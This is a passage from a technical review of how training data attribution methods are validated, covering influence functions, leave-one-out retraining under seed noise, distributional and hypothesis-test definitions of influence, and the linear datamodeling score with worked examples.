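With 40 removals, correlations up to about 0.31 in either direction would be unsurprising even if the scores were unrelated to retraining. Several of the MNIST results for deep networks fall in that range. The CIFAR-10 results are better, and Basu and colleagues suggest that these networks have less spare capacity on the harder data set. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a ResNet-18 averaged correlations of only 0.15 (Pearson) and 0.11 (Spearman) over several test images.

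### Fifty repeats on the same flowers

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. Curvature rose with depth and width, as Basu and colleagues had found, but the correlations did not fall with it. This is evidence against curvature as the explanation.

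However, Epifano and colleagues did not repeat the experiment exactly. They removed the 40 flowers with the highest training loss, retrained only the last layer of the network, and calculated the scores from that layer alone. Fitting one layer to fixed inputs is a convex problem, much like logistic regression, so this procedure could hide difficulties that depth causes elsewhere in the network.

Their own results on larger data were poor. They trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, removed the 40 most influential images and repeated the experiment ten times. Only the small network on MNIST gave a significant correlation. These results are worse than those of Basu and colleagues, whose Spearman correlations for LeNet and VGG13 on CIFAR-10 were above 0.6.

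Epifano and colleagues nevertheless argue that the checking procedure may be at fault, and they criticize the Spearman correlation, among other things. They show two plots that both have a correlation of about 0.85, but the predicted and measured changes match apart from their scale in the Iris plot and differ widely in the MNIST plot. This is a good reason to distrust a high correlation, but it doesn't explain the low correlations that led to the claim that influence functions are fragile. They concede that they could not find exactly where or why the checks fail, and they regard the accuracy of influence functions in large networks as an open question.

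### Where retraining starts

All the neural-network experiments above continued from the trained weights instead of retraining from scratch. This saves most of the computation, but it also favours the influence function, because that is a local estimate around those weights.

Basu and colleagues compared continuing from the trained weights with retraining from scratch and found that the two procedures led to similar weights and similar correlations. They concluded that continuing is a good substitute for starting over. But Bae and colleagues later found that the two procedures gave quite different correlations in their own networks. Neither result is general enough to settle which procedure a new experiment can use.

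Epifano and colleagues tracked the test loss as they continued training after removing an example. For the Iris network, the loss settled smoothly at a new value. For the MNIST network, it made sharp jumps, which they interpret as the model leaving the minimum it had reached. In that case, continuing from the trained weights no longer measures a small local response. It also doesn't measure the effect of training from scratch, because the weights still reflect the deleted image.

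### Which examples and which queries

The correlation also depends on which examples the researchers remove. In the small convolutional network, Basu and colleagues removed the 100 images with the highest scores and, separately, 100 whose scores were at the 30th percentile. With weight decay, correlations were high for the top-scored images and much lower for the others. They concluded that only the estimates for the most influential images are precise.

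But the same pattern would appear if all the estimates were equally precise. Suppose each measured change is the predicted change plus an unrelated error. The Pearson correlation is then

s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the predictions for the removed examples and e is the standard deviation of the errors. Let e be 1. If the top-ranked predictions vary widely, with s = 2, the correlation is 0.89. If the predictions for ordinary examples have s = 0.2, it is 0.20, although the errors are just as large. Basu and colleagues note that the scores at the 30th percentile did vary less than those at the top.

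Choosing examples by the absolute size of their scores can raise the correlation further, because it excludes scores near zero. For example, half the predictions might be spread evenly between 1 and 2 and the other half between −2 and −1. If the measured changes have the same values and the right signs, but in random order within each half, the Pearson correlation is still about 0.96 and the Spearman 0.75. A high correlation on such a selection may therefore show little more than that the predicted signs are correct.

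Removing only top-scored examples also can't reveal influential examples that the method missed. An example that the model fits perfectly will never be among the top 40, however much it matters when the model trains from scratch. Finding such examples requires removing randomly chosen ones, and most of those removals will have very small effects.

The correlation also depends on the query. For the small convolutional network, Spearman correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, all with high losses. For LeNet on MNIST, the Pearson correlation was 0.83 for the test image with the highest loss but only 0.28 for one with a median loss. This is probably because a query the model already handles well has a small gradient, which makes every predicted change small compared with the errors. The high-loss results are more relevant for debugging, which usually starts from a query the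 model got wrong.

### Weight decay

Weight decay typically adds λ × ‖θ‖² to the training loss, where θ is the model's weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. This adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction, which can give a flat valley in the loss a single lowest point. Damping also adds to the curvature, but only inside the influence formula. Weight decay applies during both the original training and the retraining, so it brings the model itself closer to the conditions the formula needs.

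Weight decay helped the small networks a lot. In the small convolutional network on MNIST, it raised the Spearman correlation from 0.35 to 0.87. On CIFAR-10, however, VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 all had higher correlations without it. With 40 removals per result, those differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't support a general rule that weight decay helps.

The best strength of weight decay also varies between networks. In the small convolutional network, correlations began to fall when λ exceeded 0.01, whereas in a deeper network, raising λ from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Deng and colleagues point out that the right amount of damping is also hard to choose without a known answer to tune against, and they cite a 2022 study by Zhang and Zhang in which too little damping made the scores much less accurate. Developers normally set weight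 decay to make a model accurate, so a good result from a network with an unusually strong penalty is weak evidence about the models they use.

### One example among n

Each of n training examples has weight 1/n in the average training loss, so removing one makes less difference as the data set grows. This is true even if the influence function predicts that difference perfectly.

Suppose each of the five numbers in the earlier example appears 1,000 times. The mean and query loss are still 8 and 9. Removing a single 20 now lowers the mean to 7.9976 and the query loss by 0.0144, and the formula also predicts a fall of 0.0144. The estimate is almost exact, but there is hardly any change to measure.

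Calculating a mean involves no randomness, so even a change of 0.0144 is visible. A neural network's loss also varies with the seed, and a larger data set doesn't necessarily reduce that variation. In the correlation formula above, s shrinks in proportion to 1/n while e may stay the same. If e does stay the same, ten times as much data would lower a correlation of 0.89 to 0.20, even though the predictions were no worse.

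Epifano and colleagues calculate one training example's share of the dataset, 1/n, as about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000016 for MNIST. For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, the share is less than one millionth. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters on ImageNet and chose two test images. For each, they removed the 50 highest-scored training images one at a time and continued training for two more passes through the data. The correlations between the estimated and measured effects were all below 0.15.

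Basu and colleagues then gave the original model the same two extra passes on the full dataset. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. A shift shared by all 50 retrained models would not affect a correlation, but the measured changes varied widely between the retrained models. Basu and colleagues suspect that unfinished training was partly responsible. They also question whether removing one image out of 1.2 million changes the model enough for a reliable check, and suggest removing groups of images instead.

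Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how quickly the effect of one example fades. They took 1,000 film reviews and trained logistic regression models with and without each one, using random sets of between 100 and 1,000 reviews as the rest of the training data. They averaged 1,000 comparisons at each of ten sizes. Their readout was the model's loss on new data in general, instead of its loss on one query. The average reduction in loss from adding an example closely followed

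c / k^α

where k is the number of other training examples, and c and α differ from one example to the next. The exponent α was often between 1 and 1.5. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the effect to somewhere between a tenth and about a thirtieth. Small neural networks and support vector machines followed the same kind of curve, as did models trained on two other data sets.

The usual relation between data and loss would suggest an exponent above 1. If the part of the loss that more data can remove falls as b/k^λ, the average benefit of one more example is the slope of that curve, bλ/k^(λ+1), so the exponent is 1 + λ.

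Because α varies, the examples that matter most in a small data set can differ from those that matter most in a large one. Covert and colleagues also often found that one example reduced the loss when added to some random sets and increased it when added to others of the same size. Researchers who use a tenth of the data to make leave-one-out tests practical, as Koh and Liang did for their convolutional network, may therefore get larger effects, but they can't assume that the ranking or even the signs will hold for the full data set.

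### Switching images off in a diffusion model

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found a way to remove an example exactly without retraining, and published the results in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They built each model as an ensemble of components trained on different, partly overlapping subsets of the training images. To remove a training image, they switched off every component trained on it and generated the output again.

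The remaining components were not trained on the deleted image, so the procedure doesn't estimate its influence. According to the technology news site Diario TI, the researchers also kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. Nothing is retrained, so a difference between the two pictures can't come from a new seed, and researchers can measure effects that random variation in ordinary retraining would hide.

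Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on images from seven public collections, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). Diario TI reports that the training sets ranged from 256 to 162,770 images. For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford recorded the largest change caused by removing any one training example. That change shrank as a power of training-set size, whether they compared the pictures pixel by pixel or by meaning.

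In some ensembles, researchers removed every image of one person or every work by one artist. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a trade commentary, describes two such cases. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing everything by the painter Robert Campin substantially changed a picture that resembled a painting attributed to him. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas Jones left a picture essentially unchanged.

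Each example's smaller share (1/n) of a larger dataset does not fully explain why removal has less effect as the dataset grows. Researchers at MIT report that the effect still shrank when they removed the same fraction of the data at every dataset size. They conjecture that large datasets are so redundant that the model can learn from the remaining images what it would have learned from the deleted ones.

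Switching off a component also discards what it learned from its other images, so the result could differ from training a complete model without the deleted image. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 separate diffusion models in the ordinary way and again found that the effect of deletion shrank as the dataset grew. Kaptur adds that these models used small subsets of MNIST. The evidence for larger and more varied datasets therefore depends on the ensemble architecture. Dai says that the ensembles perform very poorly with little data. The measured effects were also largest with little data, so part of the trend might reflect the quality of the models.

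The measured effects also provided a test of a simple attribution method, which credits a generated picture to the training image that looks most like it. Its error rate rose towards 100 per cent as the training sets grew. This is direct evidence that removing the closest match usually would not change the picture, and it supports Park and colleagues' earlier warning against judging attribution by visual similarity.

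Dai argues that if a generated picture stays the same whichever single training image is removed, it makes little sense to attribute the picture to any one of them. That is correct for single removals, but the picture may still depend on having at least one of several copies, as with the duplicate images that Pruthi and colleagues described.

Despite this trend, a model trained on a large collection can still memorise particular images, according to Diario TI. Kaptur puts the rate of near-copies from commercial image generators at roughly one in a million. Those generators train on around a billion images, several thousand times as many as the largest ensemble used, so applying the power law to them means extrapolating far beyond the data. MIT describes the power law's application to large language models as an open question.

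## Training on the same data many times

Ordinary retraining has no equivalent of switching off part of an ensemble. When each run has its own seed, the measured change reflects both the missing example and chance. Researchers can find out how much of the change is due to chance by training repeatedly on the same data.

### How many runs one example needs

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that removing an example raises the loss on a query by 0.001 on average, and that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs on the same data. The difference between one run without the example and one run with it then has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028, which is 28 times the effect. If the variation is normally distributed, the difference has the right sign only 51 per cent of the time.

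Averaging n runs with the example and n runs without it reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.02 × √(2/n). Reducing it to 0.0005, half the size of the effect, takes n = 3,200, or 6,400 runs in all. Even then, a significance test at the 5 per cent level would miss the effect almost half the time. An effect half as large would need four times as many runs. The 3,200 runs on the full data can be reused for every example, but each further example needs another 3,200 runs without it.

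Evaluators can remove much of this noise by using the same random choices in both runs, but the result then applies only to those choices.

### Scores that change from seed to seed

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) tested whether leave-one-out results hold when the random choices in training change. They trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Each leave-one-out retraining started from the same initial weights as the original run. They then repeated the procedure with different initial weights. For each of 200 test images, they correlated the two sets of scores across the training images. Separate experiments varied the data order or the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). The table gives the average Pearson correlations over six pairs of models.

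| Method | Different initial weights | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Leave-one-out results from one run barely predict those from another. When the initial weights changed, the two lists of the top tenth of training images had 19 per cent in common, compared with about 10 per cent for unrelated lists. In a second data set, of handwritten As and Bs, no leave-one-out correlation exceeded 0.014.

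This instability limits how well any estimate of the average effect can correlate with the effects in a single run. The effect in each run can be modeled as an average effect plus an independent deviation. If the effects in two runs have a correlation of 0.043, the unrounded figure for different initial weights, then even a perfect prediction of the average effects would have a correlation of only √0.043, or about 0.21, with either run. This limit doesn't apply to a method that predicts the effects in one particular run.

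The original form of TracIn, which uses every training step instead of a few checkpoints, can give identical examples different scores depending on the run. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that two copies of an image will almost certainly get different scores in one run, although their expected scores are the same. The checkpoint version gives both copies the same score, which makes it a closer estimate of the expected score. In K and Søgaard's experiment, scores from runs with different data orders had a correlation of 0.35 for the step-by-step version and 0.85 for the checkpoint version.

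K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining is a poor standard for neural networks, and they recommend averaging influence scores over several models. But leaving out an example may still have a well-defined average effect even when single runs are unstable, though measuring it takes many retraining runs.

A stable method can still be inaccurate. A method that gave every training image an arbitrary but fixed score would be perfectly stable and useless to a developer. The cosine similarity of gradients was among the most stable methods, but it was among the worst when K and Søgaard used the scores to find deliberately corrupted training data. Averaged TracIn scores did best at that task.

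### Effects that stand out from the noise

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) argue that users also need to know how far a score varies around its average. They treat the trained model as a random draw from the models that the data could produce, so the measured effect of removing an example and any score calculated from the model are also random. They count an effect as dominated by noise when its standard deviation exceeds its average absolute size.

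To measure this, they kept the data small enough to test every pair of a training image and a test image. One set had 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 900 test images, or 135,000 pairs. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. For the full data and for each removal, they trained ten models and saved the last five checkpoints of each, giving 50 sets of weights. They varied either the initial weights or the composition of the training batches.

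For each pair, a t-test compared the average effect with its variation. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if the example had no effect, so a high value means noise could easily explain the result. On the digits, the average p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.331 when the initial weights varied and 0.025 when only the batches varied. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.692 when the initial weights varied. When only the batches varied, it was 0.487 according to one of the paper's tables and 0.623 according to another.

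Nguyen and colleagues plot the p-values but do not state what percentage of pairs fell below the usual threshold of 0.05. They describe such pairs as rare overall, but the share depended heavily on the experiment. With the small convolutional network and fixed initial weights, almost every training digit had a detectable effect on every test digit. With a vision transformer fine-tuned on the same digits, practically no pair showed a detectable effect, and the average p-value was 0.786. With a convolutional network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, the average p-value over a sample of 1,000 pairs was 0.761.

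These averages are a rough guide at best. If no example had any effect and the test were exact, the p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, but several of the reported averages are well above that. The test compares all 50 models trained with an example against all 50 trained without it, and treats the 2,500 differences as independent. This exaggerates the evidence, because the models come from only ten runs on each side. But the test also ignores that each run with an example is paired with a run without it that started from the same weights. It therefore counts variation shared by the two runs as noise, which understates the evidence and probably explains the averages above 0.5. Comparing paired runs directly might have detected more effects.

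The data sets also limit the results. The convolutional networks classified only about 37 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, because 500 images are too few to learn the task well.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared each attribution method's average scores with the average leave-one-out effects, and found no correlation for any method in the setting they present in most detail. Averaging over ten seeds cuts noise only by a factor of about three, so the remaining noise could still obscure a correlation. However, the correlation remained weak when they kept only the pairs whose leave-one-out effects stood out from the noise. This suggests that noise doesn't explain all of the mismatch, and they connect the rest to the difference that Bae and colleagues found between local estimates and full retraining.

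The methods were better at predicting which effects would vary. For every method except the cosine similarity of gradients, the spread of the scores correlated noticeably with the spread of the leave-one-out effects. Someone with several trained models could therefore use the spread of the scores to find pairs worth testing by retraining. On the digits with varying initial weights, cosine similarity had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for leave-one-out retraining. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as overconfidence, which fits K and Søgaard's finding that a stable score can be a poor one.

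### Predicting the whole distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attribution should also predict the variation between runs. Training on a data set produces a distribution of possible models, and therefore a distribution of readouts for each query. An example's distributional influence is the difference between that distribution and the one that training without the example would produce.

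The difference can be measured in several ways. Suppose four runs with an example predict 4, 5, 5 and 6 for some query, and four runs without it predict 1, 4, 6 and 9. Both averages are 5, so the example has no influence on the mean. But the variance is 0.5 with the example and 8.5 without it. The Wasserstein distance captures changes of any kind. When each prediction is a single number, the version used here pairs the two lists in order of size and takes the square root of the average squared gap. The gaps are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the distance is √5, or about 2.2.

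Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem with one input. Removing the training point x₃₀ shifted the average prediction for a query more than removing any other point, but x₃₁ had the largest influence by Wasserstein distance. Removing x₃₁ shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, so a ranking by average effect would have understated its importance. The researchers also searched MNIST for images whose removal would change the variance of a readout a lot and its average only a little. Retraining without the selected images produced the predicted changes.

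They make such predictions by training several models on the full data and estimating, for each model, how its readout would shift without the training example. Adding these shifts to the original readouts gives an approximate sample from the new distribution. The spread can change because the shifts differ between models. In the four-run example, shifts of −3, −1, +1 and +3 average to zero but still move the outer predictions further apart.

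In one test, a neural network was trained to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients, and a subset of the data was removed. The predicted distribution was closer to that of the retrained models than the original distribution was, both in its mean and by Wasserstein distance. The comparison with the original distribution matters because removing a single example from a large data set hardly changes the distribution, so a prediction of no change would also come close.

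Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy, not broken, and that influence functions may still predict its effects when the measured correlation is low. The seed-noise calculation supports the first claim. Noise could explain a low correlation, but a low correlation is no evidence that the estimates are right. Nguyen and colleagues also found weak correlations among low-noise pairs, which counts against noise as the whole explanation.

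### Influence functions without a convex loss

The same paper gives a new derivation of the influence function. It starts from unrolled differentiation, the approach behind MAGIC, and tracks how far the weights would move if one example counted slightly less. Call this sensitivity r. At each step, the training program moves the weights, and r changes too. Averaged over the random choice of batches, the change in r is

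(step size) × (example gradient − Hessian × r)

The example gradient keeps pushing r in one direction, while the curvature pulls it back. If training settles at a minimum, r stops changing when the Hessian times r equals the example gradient. r is then the inverse Hessian times the example gradient, which is the shift in the influence function before multiplication by 1/n.

In the five-number example, the model's guess has settled at 8, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the number 20 is −12. With a step size of 0.5, r goes from 0 to −6, then −9, then −10.5, and approaches −12. Multiplying −12 by 1/5 gives −2.4, the shift that the influence function predicted.

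The argument also holds when the loss has several minima. Each run may end at a different minimum, and the influence function then describes how that run's endpoint would shift. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that r converges in this way, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. No curvature pulls r back in those directions, so that component depends on the run's history. On the concrete data, the flat directions hardly affected the readouts. The correlation between the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training, and it was higher with smaller steps.

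The proof still requires step sizes that shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Training must approach a minimum quickly once it is near one, and the example's gradient must have no component in directions where the loss is flat at that minimum. The proof also assumes that r stays bounded. This may be hard to satisfy, at least over training runs of the length Schioppa and colleagues studied, because they measured exponential growth in the distance between runs with slightly different weights on an example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect r to grow without limit if training ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some directions.

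A second proof instead assumes that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which weights with a lower loss are more probable. When nearly all the probability lies at the lowest loss, moving each model's weights by the influence function is the best small adjustment for turning the original distribution into the one with the example slightly reweighted.

Both results concern a slight change in an example's weight, and removing the example completely can have a different effect. In the earlier two-parameter model, giving the second example slightly less weight doesn't change where training ends, even when training starts from scratch, but removing it leaves b at 0.

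### Influence as a hypothesis test

Two training examples can have the same average effect and still matter differently to a developer. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with one whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Removing the first guarantees an improvement for a developer who will retrain only once. A developer who trains 30 models and keeps the best would prefer to remove the second, because the chance that at least one model improves by 1 point is about 96 per cent.

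Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily someone could tell whether the example was in the training data. If a coin toss decided whether to remove the example before a run, an observer guessing the outcome from the readout alone could make two kinds of mistake. The observer could guess that the example was removed when it was present, with probability α, or that it was present when it was removed, with probability β. Requiring stronger evidence before guessing "removed" lowers α and raises β. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible β for each α, and a more influential example has a lower curve.

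Curves can cross, so they don't always give a ranking. Panda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the curve for a process made of many small steps approaches the curve for telling apart two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Its only parameter is μ, the distance between their means:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal distribution. Examples can then be ranked by μ, whose sign gives the direction of the effect.

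If the readouts in the seed-noise calculation are normally distributed, μ is 0.001/0.02, or 0.05. An observer who allows a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a removal would detect a real one only 5.5 per cent of the time. The seed-noise calculation requires 8/μ² runs on each side, which is again 3,200.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without the example, or thousands when μ is this small. The f-INE algorithm instead takes repeated measurements during a single run. At each checkpoint, it calculates how closely the query gradient matches the gradients of a random batch that includes the example, and does the same for a batch that excludes it. It subtracts the corresponding measurements made on an auxiliary model to reduce the dependence between checkpoints. It then tries many thresholds for telling the two sets of measurements apart, calculates μ for each and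 keeps the one with the largest absolute value.

This shortcut departs from the definition because the model has trained on the example throughout, so neither set of measurements comes from a model trained without it. Keeping the largest μ also makes the result sensitive to chance extremes.

Panda and colleagues tested consistency by shuffling the data and comparing which examples each method selected in different runs. On a subset of MNIST, f-INE's selections overlapped more between runs than those of influence functions, TRAK and TracIn. The team also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B three times on a set of instructions to which they had added 50 biased against a chosen subject. For each instruction, they divided the standard deviation of its three scores by their absolute mean. This ratio, averaged over all instructions, was 64 per cent lower for f-INE than for LESS, a version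 of TracIn adapted to language models.

A standard deviation from three runs is crude, and dividing it by the mean may favour f-INE, because a score that averages near zero gets a very large ratio and choosing the largest μ tends to keep f-INE's scores away from zero. Measuring consistency also only compares a method's scores with each other across runs, and Panda and colleagues report no check of the scores against retraining.

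Some evidence suggests that f-INE's scores are useful. When Joe Biden was the chosen subject, the top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the biased instructions, compared with 44 per cent for LESS. One subtly biased story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS. The average gradient similarities with and without the story were close, but only one of the two distributions had a long tail.

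### Mean, distribution or one run

A single retraining with a new seed is one draw from a distribution, so evaluators have to state what a validation test is meant to measure. To measure the mean effect, they need several runs on each version of the data and should report the standard error of the difference. TRAK suits this target because it averages over several trained models. Noise left in the measured averages lowers the linear datamodeling score, but evaluators can correct for it.

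If the target is the distribution, the test has to compare spreads or whole sets of readouts, which can take even more runs. With 50 runs and normally distributed readouts, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about 10 per cent, so a change of a few per cent in the spread would be too small to detect.

Measuring the effect in one particular run requires the altered run to repeat every random choice of the original. MAGIC's derivatives describe this effect. Averaging the comparison over other seeds would test the wrong quantity, because K and Søgaard's results suggest that the effects in one run can be almost unrelated to those in another.

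The choice depends on what the developer wants to know. Someone investigating a fault in a deployed model wants to know about the run that produced it. Someone deciding which data to delete before training a new model can't know how the next run will turn out, so the mean effect is the best single forecast. In the seed-noise calculation, even a perfect forecast of the mean would differ in sign from the result of a single retraining 49 per cent of the time.

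## Retraining on random subsets: the linear datamodeling score

Measuring the average effect of one example can take thousands of training runs, and the runs without that example don't help to check any other. Most evaluators therefore now train models on random subsets of the data, each often containing half of it, instead of removing one example at a time. They then check whether the influence scores predict how the readout changes between subsets. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK in 2023.

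### Larger effects and reusable models

Two random halves of a data set differ in thousands of examples, so their models should differ far more than two models whose data differ by one example. Suppose that the effects of examples simply add up, and that the effects of single examples on a query have a standard deviation of σ. Across random halves of n examples, the combined effect of the missing examples has a standard deviation of about

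σ × √n / 2

For 50,000 examples, this is 112 times σ. In the earlier seed-noise calculation, the loss on a query had a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs on the same data. If σ is 0.001, the choice of half typically changes the loss by about 0.11, more than five times the noise. Perfect scores would then have a correlation of 0.98 with the results of one run per subset, compared with only 0.05 for single removals.

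The test also remains more useful as data sets grow. If each example's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the differences between models trained on random halves shrink only in proportion to 1/√n.

Retraining on a random half of the examples leaves out the other half, so each retrained model helps to check every score. Park and colleagues trained 500 models on each data set and used them to compare eight attribution methods on 2,000 queries. They could check a ninth method with the same models once they had its scores.

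### Datamodels

LDS grew out of datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in *Datamodels* (2022). A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a readout from the list of examples in the training set. To build one, researchers train many models on random subsets and measure the readout of each. As Park and colleagues describe the procedure, a regression then finds the weights β, one for each training example, that minimise

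average over subsets of (sum of β over the subset's examples − readout)² + λ × (sum of all |β|)

The first part measures how badly the weights predict the readouts. The second part penalises large weights, with a strength set by λ, and makes many of them exactly zero. This suits neural networks, because the readout for a query often depends on only a few training examples.

The weights are influence scores computed from retraining, without gradients or a Hessian. Park and colleagues call datamodels an oracle of sorts for LDS because they directly fit what LDS tests. But the regression needs up to 60,000 trained models for CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10) and 300,000 for CIFAR-10.

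A simpler retraining estimate shows why so many models are needed. It scores an example by the average readout of the models trained without it, minus the average for those trained with it. If all the variation between models comes from additive effects of the n training examples, scores from m models have a correlation of about √(m/(m + n)) with the true combined effects on new subsets. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, 5,000 models would give a correlation of 0.30, and 300,000 would give 0.93. The penalty in a datamodel can improve on this when most effects are near zero, but the number of unknowns is still large.

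Checking existing scores requires retraining far fewer models than fitting new scores does, because the evaluator estimates only one correlation for each query. Park and colleagues say that checking requires 100 to 500 models.

### The protocol

LDS requires five steps.

1. Choose a fraction α and draw M random subsets, each containing αn of the n training examples. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets with α = 0.5.
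2. Train R models on each subset with different seeds, and average their readouts for every query. Park and colleagues used R = 5.
3. For every query and every subset, add up the influence scores of the examples that the subset leaves out.
4. For each query, calculate the Spearman correlation between the M sums and the M averaged readouts.
5. Average the correlations over all queries.

Park and colleagues add up the scores of the examples that stay in the training set. Adding up the scores of the removed examples instead gives the same LDS, as long as the sign is chosen consistently. The scores of all the examples have a fixed total, so when one sum rises, the other falls by the same amount.

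A correlation from 100 subsets has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true value is near zero, so the result for a single query is rough. Averaging over 2,000 queries helps, but the errors don't fully cancel because the queries share the same subsets. Park and colleagues therefore resample the subsets many times to get a confidence interval. Deng and colleagues checked how stable LDS was for the *dattri* benchmark by repeating the calculation with five independent collections of subsets. The results varied little, except for methods whose LDS was close to zero.

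### Five subsets of the small example

The model that guesses the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 illustrates the calculation. Its influence scores were +7.2, +4.8, +2.4, 0 and −14.4, and the query loss is the squared difference between the guess and 5. The table shows five subsets of three numbers. Training this model involves no randomness, so one training run per subset is enough.

| Numbers kept | Numbers removed | Sum of removed scores | Mean after retraining | Query loss after retraining |
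|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 8, 20 | −14.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 6, 8 | 4, 20 | −9.6 | 5.33 | 0.11 |
| 2, 4, 20 | 6, 8 | +2.4 | 8.67 | 13.4 |
| 4, 8, 20 | 2, 6 | +9.6 | 10.67 | 32.1 |
| 6, 8, 20 | 2, 4 | +12.0 | 11.33 | 40.1 |

From lowest to highest, the sums rank the subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the measured losses rank them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. Two ranks are wrong by one place each, so the squared rank differences add up to 2. Without ties, the Spearman correlation is

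1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (M × (M² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

With only one query, this is also the LDS. The mistake occurs because the influence function treats the loss as a straight line, so a lower mean always looks better, even though a mean of 4 is further from 5 than a mean of 5.33 is. Using all ten possible subsets of three numbers gives an LDS of 0.94.

### Choosing a readout

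If the readout were the model's guess instead of its loss, the LDS would be exactly 1. The guess is the mean of three numbers, and each number contributes to it separately, so the influence scores for the guess rank those means perfectly.

The loss isn't a sum of separate contributions from each number. Training on 2, 4 and 8 gives a lower loss than training on 2, 4 and 6, but training on 2, 20 and 8 gives a higher loss than training on 2, 20 and 6. No fixed set of five scores can therefore rank all ten subsets correctly, so part of the shortfall from 1 comes from the readout rather than the influence function.

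Park and colleagues also point out that, for neural networks, the LDS of every additive method has a ceiling below 1 if the readout is far from a linear function of which examples are present. For classifiers, they use the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for that class. Earlier theory and experiments had found this quantity to be close to linear.

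They also removed tanh, an S-shaped function, from the last part of BERT because it flattened extreme outputs, and this raised the LDS. Bae and colleagues kept tanh when they later tested SOURCE with BERT on some of the same data. They also found that averaging more runs per subset raised the LDS of most methods. Differences in LDS between papers can therefore reflect the evaluation as much as the attribution methods.

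### TRAK and the methods before it

The table gives the LDS that Park and colleagues reported in 2023. The number in brackets is how many trained models each method used to compute its scores. QNLI is a dataset of question-and-sentence pairs, and the model has to tell whether the sentence answers the question.

| Data and model | TRAK | TracIn | Influence function | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
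| CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 | 0.203 (5) | 0.056 (100) | – | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |

TRAK did much better than the other gradient methods and needed far fewer models than datamodels. On CIFAR-10, its scores took 20 minutes to compute on one processor, compared with 2,500 minutes for datamodels. Datamodels can still outperform TRAK when they use more models.

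These values are low in absolute terms. If the summed scores and the readouts are roughly normally distributed, an LDS of 0.27 means that the scores correctly predict which of two random halves gives the higher readout about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The comparison also puts influence functions at a disadvantage, because Park and colleagues calculated them for the last layer only. When they included more layers, the solver diverged or ran out of memory. They also designed TRAK to do well on LDS. For CIFAR-10, they chose how many of TRAK's scores to set to zero by maximising LDS, although they measured it on the models used to compute the scores, not on the test models.

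### Curvature, ensembles and unfinished training

Better approximations changed the ranking of the methods. In 2024, Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on networks with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. They used 100 subsets in every experiment, with 5 to 100 seeds per subset, so measuring the ground truth for one small regression task took 10,000 training runs. They computed influence functions with EK-FAC and included nearly all the layers. The table shows the LDS for a small network on a tenth of FashionMNIST.

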